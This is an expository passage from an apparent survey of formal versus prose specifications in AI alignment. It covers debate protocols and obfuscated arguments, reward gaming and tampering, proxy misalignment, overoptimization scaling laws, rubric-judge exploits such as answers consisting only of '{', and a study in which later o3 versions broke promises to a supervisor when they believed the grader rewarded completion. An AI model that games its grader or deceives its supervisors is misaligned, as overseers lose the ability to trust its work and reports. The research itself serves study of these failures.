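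Bob's estimates must also be consistent. If he treated the 1,000 claims as independent, his estimates would imply a chance of more than one in three that *N* has no factors, although he knows it has some. Alice could win by pointing out the contradiction. The protocol therefore has Bob estimate the probability of each claim given the answers to the earlier claims. If the first 999 ranges contain no factor, Bob can say that the last one certainly does, so his estimates imply that Alice's claims can't all be true.

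The authors compare this to a programmer who submits tangled code that probably contains a bug. A reviewer who can't find the bug can still say that the code is unlikely to work and ask for tests. If the programmer doesn't know where the bug is either, the tests can't show that the reviewer was too pessimistic.

One half of the main theorem is that, for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward low without needing much more computing power than she has. The computing power he needs rises exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the theorem requires Alice to make only a few at a time. She would have to divide the numbers into 1,000 ranges over several rounds, for example by splitting them ten ways in each of three rounds.

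The other half is that an honest Alice can earn a minimum reward whatever Bob does. Rewards grow from round to round, so when a lying Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge, Alice gains more than she has lost so far. For this to hold, Alice must know the answers to all the smaller claims, and her argument must be **stable**, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't add up to a large error about the main one.

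### Why a 100-step proof is not stable

Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob gives each step a probability of 99%. If he treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice knows that every step is certain, but she can gain at most one percentage point by challenging any one of them, because Bob's estimate for each step is only that far off. Bob has hidden an error of about 63 percentage points in the conclusion by spreading it across the 100 steps.

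Bob can do this honestly. If he can't tell whether a proof is sound or has one false step somewhere, 99% for each step is a reasonable guess. The protocol protects the judge from the false proof by having the judge distrust the sound one too.

An argument that relies on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable. If a conclusion needs the support of only a majority of 99 independent studies, lowering each study's reliability from 100% to 99% hardly affects the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice can make an argument stable if enough independent evidence supports each human judgment in it, because the judge can take a vote. They compare this to how scientists drop one study at a time from a review to see whether its conclusion changes.

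The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all 99 studies used the same faulty instrument, they could all be wrong, and the vote would give false confidence. Stability by itself matters only for usefulness, because an honest Bob can still resist a lie when an argument is unstable. But if designers create stability by voting, the judge can trust the result only if the evidence is independent.

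### Whether the new protocol solves the original problem

Beth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem she had reported. She had asked how a judge could distinguish long, fragile arguments that are honest from similar ones that hide an error. She thought the new protocol didn't solve her original examples. The difficulty was to keep out false arguments without also losing honest ones. She had never said that keeping out false arguments was impossible, since a judge can always ignore anything that might be obfuscated.

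The team behind the protocol agreed with part of this. They had already said that they offered one route to stability and hadn't shown that most questions have stable arguments. But they thought many people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that the problem threatened only a protocol's usefulness. They thought the theorem should change those people's minds.

Barnes is right about her examples, as the 100-step proof shows. The theorem still achieves more than a rule of ignoring suspicious arguments, because it lets stable arguments through and doesn't require the judge to recognise which ones are suspicious. Barnes hoped for a protocol that would also let debaters use their understanding of a subject. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a step in the proof of the factor test is right, but not whether a range contains a factor. A judge who learned of that difference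 through the debate could trust the proof and reject the argument about ranges.

She also called the paper's title misleading and expected a new one. The authors kept the title, but a version from July 2026 acknowledges an error in the original main theorem and corrects it with the help of three additional authors. Harms's formula had also been public with a mistake, but here the authors could fix the mistake and keep the approach.

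The correction included a new definition of stability. The original definition used the probability of each claim given the answers before it, and required errors to shrink as they passed from the smaller claims to the main one. The new definition uses the overall probability of each claim, so it also covers errors that occur together. It lets errors grow by up to a factor ρ at each level, but the minimum reward for an honest Alice falls to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels.

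### Putting a limit on sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues used the same measure, called **fractional block sensitivity**, to build a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he chooses one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

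Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, because otherwise at least 50 papers would still support it. Even if Bob doesn't know which claims are false, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false one by picking one of the 66 papers at random. If Alice relies on only 50 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50.

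The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of the best chance Bob can guarantee himself, so it is about 4 in the first case, about 50 in the second, and 100 for the 100-step proof. Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is one in 64, so running the debate about 300 times would catch a liar about 99% of the time. Checking every claim in such an argument, with 99 claims at each split, would take 970,299 checks.

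This design removes two weaknesses of the 2025 guarantee. That guarantee held only on average, so Alice might have got away with lying about a few questions. Bob's best reply in the earlier protocol also depended on Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended training Bob several times for every change to Alice. Under the new rules, each debater has a single honest strategy that works against any opponent, provided Alice has an argument within the sensitivity limit.

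The limit still excludes Barnes's fragile arguments. If the limit is 10, Alice's 100-step proof loses even though every step is correct. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound: the number of checks must grow in proportion to ρ^*d* under any rules that treat human judgment as a black box. The loose rules of the early debates were faults in the wording by the repair test, because the designers could fix them. The difficulty with fragile arguments has returned after every repair, and the lower bound explains why further changes to the rules may not remove it. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's own ability to solve the problems could help, which is close to what Barnes wanted.

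### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one that was based on debate and combined theorems with experimental evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as one contribution to such a case and say many gaps remain.

The theorem depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. It lets both debaters draw on the same set of abilities, which is realistic if they are copies of one model. But if Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide a flaw from Bob. The team suggested that developers could let Bob see Alice's reasoning.

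The human judge also draws counterexamples. One reader imagined judges who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could choose claims on which the judge's answers conflict, and Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. The team replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate an argument that people could in principle check in full. If human bias would distort the full check, debate may give the wrong answer too, though some rules might resist some kinds of bias. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debate's transcript conveys to the judge.

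Experiments haven't yet filled these gaps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in tests where language models both debated and judged. Li and colleagues note that developers have trained models on mathematics with a related scheme, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works, think most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer studies that test whether well-trained judges who engage closely with each debate almost always reach the right answer.

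## When training, not a critic, finds the counterexample: reward modelling

In the physics debates, people found exploits by trying to win. Reward modelling doesn't need people to find them, because training an agent to score well is a search for anything that scores well. If the score has a loophole, training may find it even if no critic has thought of it. Researchers can therefore compare formulas and prose by what happens when a system optimizes them, as well as by what critics say.

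A learned reward model is an odd kind of formal statement. It gives every answer an exact number, but nobody wrote it or can read it. Armstrong used algebra to derive an exploit from AUP, but a critic can't do that with a learned reward model.

### The problems that the 2018 proposal listed

Leike and colleagues described five challenges for their own proposal. People may be unable to give enough feedback. The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike the ones people judged. The agent may find loopholes in the reward, or do something unacceptable while still learning. Even with the right reward, the agent may fail to learn the behaviour the reward favours.

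They called one kind of loophole possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A player of *Super Mario World*, for instance, can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. Loopholes are hard to rule out because designers also want to allow good solutions that surprise them. For example, no human would have recommended the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in one famous game, but it turned the game in the program's favour.

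The paper also reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct loopholes as the agent finds them.

So readers could see the main flaw in the proposal's prose, although they couldn't tell from it how serious the flaw would be. The proposal's one existence proof was less informative. It shows that if any behaviour avoids all the known safety problems, some reward function leads to that behaviour, namely one that rewards the agent only while its history is in the set of acceptable histories. This is true, but nobody can write down that set. Leike and colleagues recognised that a reward model would still have to learn such a function from limited feedback.

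### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

Reward modelling assumes that a system can learn people's preferences from their behaviour, including which answers they mark as better. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is the person's reward function, and the planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, with whatever biases the person has. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed. Then

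(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A rational person who wants *R* therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the reverse. If someone drinks tea every morning and never coffee, at least three explanations fit that behaviour.

| How the person chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
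| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Watching more mornings won't help, because all three explanations predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remained. It can also lead to large losses, because whatever the observer does to help, some goal compatible with the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

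Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only a few extra symbols, so the two are about equally simple. Explanations like the three in the table are also close to the simplest possible, because each adds little to a description of the behaviour. These results hold in any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They would not hold in a language designed to give the true explanation a one-character name.

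Armstrong and Mindermann argued the last step in prose. To conclude that simplicity favours the wrong answer, they needed to show that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated than the explanations in the table, which they offered as a conjecture. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of a person would have to specify how strong that bias is for wine and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't define "sensible" formally, and noted that a definition would probably already solve the problem.

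Critics writing in prose had made the basic point long before. Armstrong and Mindermann trace it to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A reader of Hume could still have hoped that a preference for simplicity would supply that assumption, but the mathematics showed that it does not.

The theorem doesn't show that reward modelling must fail. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Developers build in such an assumption when they treat a rater's choice of one answer as a sign that the rater prefers it. But when raters favour confident answers, more ratings can't show whether they value confidence or are making a mistake.

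### What happens to values that the reward leaves out

Suppose developers get past this problem but reward only some of the things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world with several attributes and assumed that people always want more of each. The agent's reward, called a proxy, counts only some of these attributes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, with engagement and diversity in between. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts with good diversity and well-being,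 and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent improves the site. After the midpoint, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the agent eventually eliminates diversity and well-being.

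Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens for any proxy that always rises with the attributes it counts. If the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, going too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state. Diminishing returns are one common reason it does. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

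The model is open to a premise objection because it assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, so the agent can always get a little more of what the proxy counts by giving up something the proxy omits. If better community well-being also increased revenue, the agent would have a reason to protect it. The counterexample also requires the agent to optimize fully, and the table shows that partial optimization can be beneficial.

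People knew the general lesson from the story of King Midas, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell. Leike and colleagues had warned in prose that if people neglect to assess one aspect of a result, the agent might push it in an arbitrary direction. The theorem shows that when attributes share resources, the direction is always down, even if the agent is indifferent to the omitted attribute.

Stating the conditions also suggested two repairs. The first is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is an ideal impact measure, and its usual difficulty is that the designers would need the agent to protect things they couldn't list. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy to reward whatever they care about most at the moment. That works if the agent changes the world slowly enough and doesn't stop people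 from updating its goal, so it depends on corrigibility.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the reward function includes a small reward for an instrumental goal, a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a much larger reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state with little reward. It gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

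### Measuring the point where a higher score stops helping

These theorems predict that optimizing an imperfect reward will help for a while and then do harm, but they don't predict when. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

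They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, the model changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The distance *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

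Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the shape of the curve. Under simple assumptions about the noise, random error would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never fall. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. A penalty on moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

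Some developers later trained language models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. If having an explicit reward function had caused the problem, this change should have removed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. Language models tend to exploit judges' frequent preference for longer answers, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. By the repair test, this supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that maximising causes the problem, whether people teach a goal or write it as an equation.

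The measurements still have gaps. The gold model is also a learned model, so it may share some of the proxies' errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve changes with the number of human comparisons, the quantity a developer can most easily buy more of.

### When a rubric becomes a formula

For questions in medicine or science that have no single checkable answer, developers now often write the target in prose. They give each question a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "mentions when the patient should see a doctor". A language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the simplest case, the reward is

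weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A rubric written in prose becomes a formula when a judge must answer yes or no to each criterion and the model learns from the total. The owner of the household robot could answer any objection with "I meant within reason," but the rubric's writer has no chance to say this during training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a small language model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies check the results. Every 25 training steps, they measured how many of the judge's newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected.

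| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges kept making the same few kinds of mistake. When a criterion required two things, they accepted answers that had only one. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both. These mistakes are errors of interpretation, and a better judge removes most of them.

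The second problem remained with a better judge. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on medical questions to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

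Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving things out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which tested nine faulty rewards, would classify this mostly as misweighting, where the reward covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance. It also resembles the recommendation site, where attributes that weren't rewarded declined as the others rose. The evidence is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they couldn't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

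The checkers noticed the decline when they had no rubric to follow, but nobody had trained a model to please them. Their result therefore doesn't show that a loose instruction to judge overall quality escapes the flaw. A fair comparison would require training a model to satisfy that instruction too.

Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, and removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Dropout makes any single criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add missing criteria.

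### Which loopholes training finds

Loose instructions do fail under pressure. Even when the task is as simple as deciding whether an answer to a maths problem matches the correct one, some judges accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether they could predict which of these flaws a model would exploit first.

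A model learns an exploit only if it produces the exploit and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied how often the model produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the result the pattern's exposure. If a model answers "{" 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, "{" earns about 3.5 rewards per training step of 256 answers. If the model writes "Thought process:" only 0.5% of the time, that pattern earns about 1.1, even if the judge accepts it 86% of the time. Training should therefore find "{" first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" more often.

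In their main experiment, models began to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. Models exploited the judge only on hard problems, where they rarely earn a reward honestly and a trick the judge accepts stands out.

Lyu and colleagues also ran a version of the repair test. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. The rule didn't fix the judge's general weakness, and the model found another pattern every time. They had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

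However, they had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training to get these results. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, and models without planted patterns exploited nothing in 300 steps. A critic, who searches everything the rule permits, would have found the flaw in minutes by testing the judge. Training might have taken far longer or missed it, because it searches near what the model already does. The same limit applies to exploits derived from formulas, since a trained agent would have to stumble on some version of Armstrong's subagent before the reward could reinforce it.

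Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the judge instead. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. Models exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality.

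The exploitation also reduced the model's real ability. On a set of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Specifications for a model's whole behaviour

A rubric covers one question, but some developers also write general principles for everything a model does. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments become the training signal. OpenAI publishes a long document called the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework", although it is written in ordinary prose. Human readers can fill in what such a document leaves open. For example, the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* approves of one part under "reasonable interpretations" of the spirit of a rule.

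*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models manage this. The researchers paired values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of scores. More than 70,000 requests divided most of the models.

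Disagreement among models was a good guide to problems in the specification. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec, and had three models judge whether they did. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five. All five broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. For example, the specification told models to assume users have good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information. These principles conflict when a request might come from a researcher or an attacker, and the model violates one of them whether it helps or refuses.

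The judges disagreed as well. One parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Overall, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

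When all five models fail, the cause could be a shared fault in their training rather than a contradiction in the text. The researchers read examples and found real conflicts in them, but didn't establish what share of the failures those conflicts explain. They also tested finished models, so they didn't observe what happens when a model trains against an ambiguous rule.

Still, the results show that when a target, unlike a formula, contains no number that settles a conflict between two goals, each judge settles it in its own way, and critics can't predict the outcome from the text. Zhang and colleagues found a way to measure the vagueness that critics object to, since the cases where judges disagree show which sentences in the target need work.

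One response is to add more rules, but OpenAI has moved towards relying more on judgment. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that included default guidance on formatting and conversational style. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and dropped much of that detail. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that instructions cannot cover every case, and that more capable models then have to use judgment. OpenAI kept some firm limits and is looking for ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles. With fewer detailed rules, there are fewer chances for rules to conflict or for a model to follow their wording but not their intent. But more then depends on how the model and its judges interpret a value, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the most disagreement.

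### Following the text or following the grader

So far, each failure has come from a gap between the target and what people wanted. A model could also learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards, which would be a problem even if the grader had rewarded the right things throughout training. Such a model would behave perfectly as long as the grader and the developers agreed, so nobody could detect the problem from its behavior during that time.

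*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used training to convey this information because a capable model might disbelieve it in a prompt or recognise a test.

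The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then received a coding task that was hard to finish without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
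| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral weight, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when its preference conflicted with that of users or leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. For one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

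To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four tests it placed the user-pleasing model slightly closer to the grader than to the users. The researchers thought they had trained that model less successfully than the others.

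This kind of failure doesn't depend on whether the target is a formula or a paragraph. In the honesty experiment, the invented documents clearly described what the leadership wanted, and the late model usually did what it believed the grader would reward. Rewriting the rubric would change how such a model behaves when graded, but perhaps not elsewhere. Carey's faulty agents ignored people because their model of the reward was wrong, whereas a model like this could understand the reward perfectly and still act against its developers' wishes.

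## Evidence from other fields on precise and loose wording

A model that learns what its grader will accept is much like a manager who reads an accounting rule to see what auditors will accept. Accounting researchers have compared how managers act under precise and loose rules. Other researchers have measured how readers respond to equations, and cryptographers have decades of experience with systems that attackers broke despite a proof of security. None of this work concerns AI safety proposals, but some of it has the samples and comparisons that the alignment cases lack.

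### Accounting rules with and without a number

Suppose a company leases a machine for most of its working life. A precise standard might require the company to report the lease as a debt if the payments total at least 90% of the machine's price. A manager who wants to keep the debt off the books can negotiate payments that total 89%. A looser standard might require the company to report a debt whenever a lease is really a purchase. The manager then has no number to stay below, but can argue that this lease isn't a purchase.

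Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions when they believed a client was trying to manage earnings, which means making the year's profit look higher or lower than it should. They found that managers were more likely to structure a transaction to get the result they wanted, as with the 89% lease, when the standard was precise, and more likely to try without such structuring when it was imprecise. Auditors were also less likely to require a correction when an attempt was structured under a precise standard or unstructured under an imprecise one.

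An auditor could not cite a violation when a manager met the letter of a precise rule, and could not show that the manager had crossed a clear line when the rule was vague. Vagueness helped the managers who had to follow the rule, whereas with the household robot it protected the owner who wrote it. A prose rule for an AI system may be open to the same abuse if the system interprets the rule itself.

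The survey can't show which kind of standard leads to more evasion, because it covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and they may have missed more attempts under one kind of standard than under the other. Besides responding to wording, auditors more often required a correction when they considered an attempt material, when it raised the year's profit, or when it came from a small client.

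*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) directly compared a precise accounting standard with a looser one in two experiments with chief financial officers (CFOs). The CFOs were less likely to report aggressively under the looser standard. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising given how much language models differed where OpenAI's Model Spec left room for interpretation. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, made the CFOs report less aggressively under the precise standard but had no effect under the looser one.

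These experiments are the best causal evidence that precise wording makes exploitation more likely, but they apply only partly to AI systems. A CFO who reads a principle too generously may have to defend that reading to auditors, regulators or a court. Only the grader judges a model in training, so the model will learn a generous reading if the grader accepts it. Both standards were written in prose, so the experiments tested the effect of precision, not of mathematical notation.

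### How equations affect readers

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and showed them two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and presented an equation that made no sense in either study. Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100.

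| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience of reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. The effect was modest compared with the variation between individuals (a standard deviation of 21 points). Eriksson cautions that something other than mathematical training may explain the difference between fields. But in an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience similarly made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

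Readers who can't check a formula may therefore give a safety proposal undeserved credit for including it. This is the opposite of the worry that mathematics makes ideas look worse than they are, although both could happen to the same proposal at different times. Eriksson measured first impressions in a five-minute task and didn't ask participants to look for flaws.

Equations may also reduce the number of readers. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received from other researchers by 2011. After adjusting for length and journal, they found that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. For citations from non-theoretical papers, the figure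 was 35%. Equations in an appendix had no measurable effect.

Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to differ between journals. This model fitted better, and in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, citations rose with equation density. Gibbons also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory rather than put off by equations. Citation counts can't distinguish the two explanations.

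A similar dispute arose over physics papers. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas plotted equations against citations in *Physical Review Letters* and saw no relationship. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, analyzed the same data statistically and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. In their *Reply to Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016), Kollmer and colleagues argued that such trends cannot be reliably attributed to mathematics. The association therefore appears in a second field, but it is much weaker there and its cause is still in doubt.

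Citations measure attention, but a paper can lose readers and still keep the ones who would find its mistakes. In the biology data, theorists cited papers with many equations no less than others, and they cited the long ones more. The remaining readers were probably those best able to check the mathematics. But objections to a premise often come from people who know the facts but not the proof technique. If equations put off engineers who know how AI systems behave, a false assumption could go uncorrected longer than a mistake in the algebra.

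Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving less important equations to an appendix. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, objected that authors then explain the equations less carefully and reviewers are less likely to check them. They also gave an example of the harm in avoiding mathematics. One of them had helped to describe a model of immunity to malaria entirely in analogies, which they later couldn't translate into a formal description, so other scientists had almost nothing to build on. Fernandes (2012) similarly argued that readers of Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics can understand the theory without mathematics but can't do any work in it.

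### Security proofs that attackers got around

Dai and Christiano both cited cryptography when they argued about formal statements, and the field's record is detailed enough to show how proofs of safety fail. A typical security theorem states that any efficient attack of a specified kind would also solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. It combines a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, an assumption about what is hard, and a proof. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2019) describe failures in all four parts.

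Koblitz and Menezes list ten major proofs that were wrong, all for systems of practical importance. Seven of them appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences. It took between two and eleven years for anyone to publish each mistake, and at least seven years in six of the ten cases. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish and reviewers' short deadlines. Authors also usually put their proofs in an appendix that reviewers aren't expected to read, which is the danger Chitnis and Smith described. So it was not unusual for the flaw in Harms's corrigibility formula to last 17 months.

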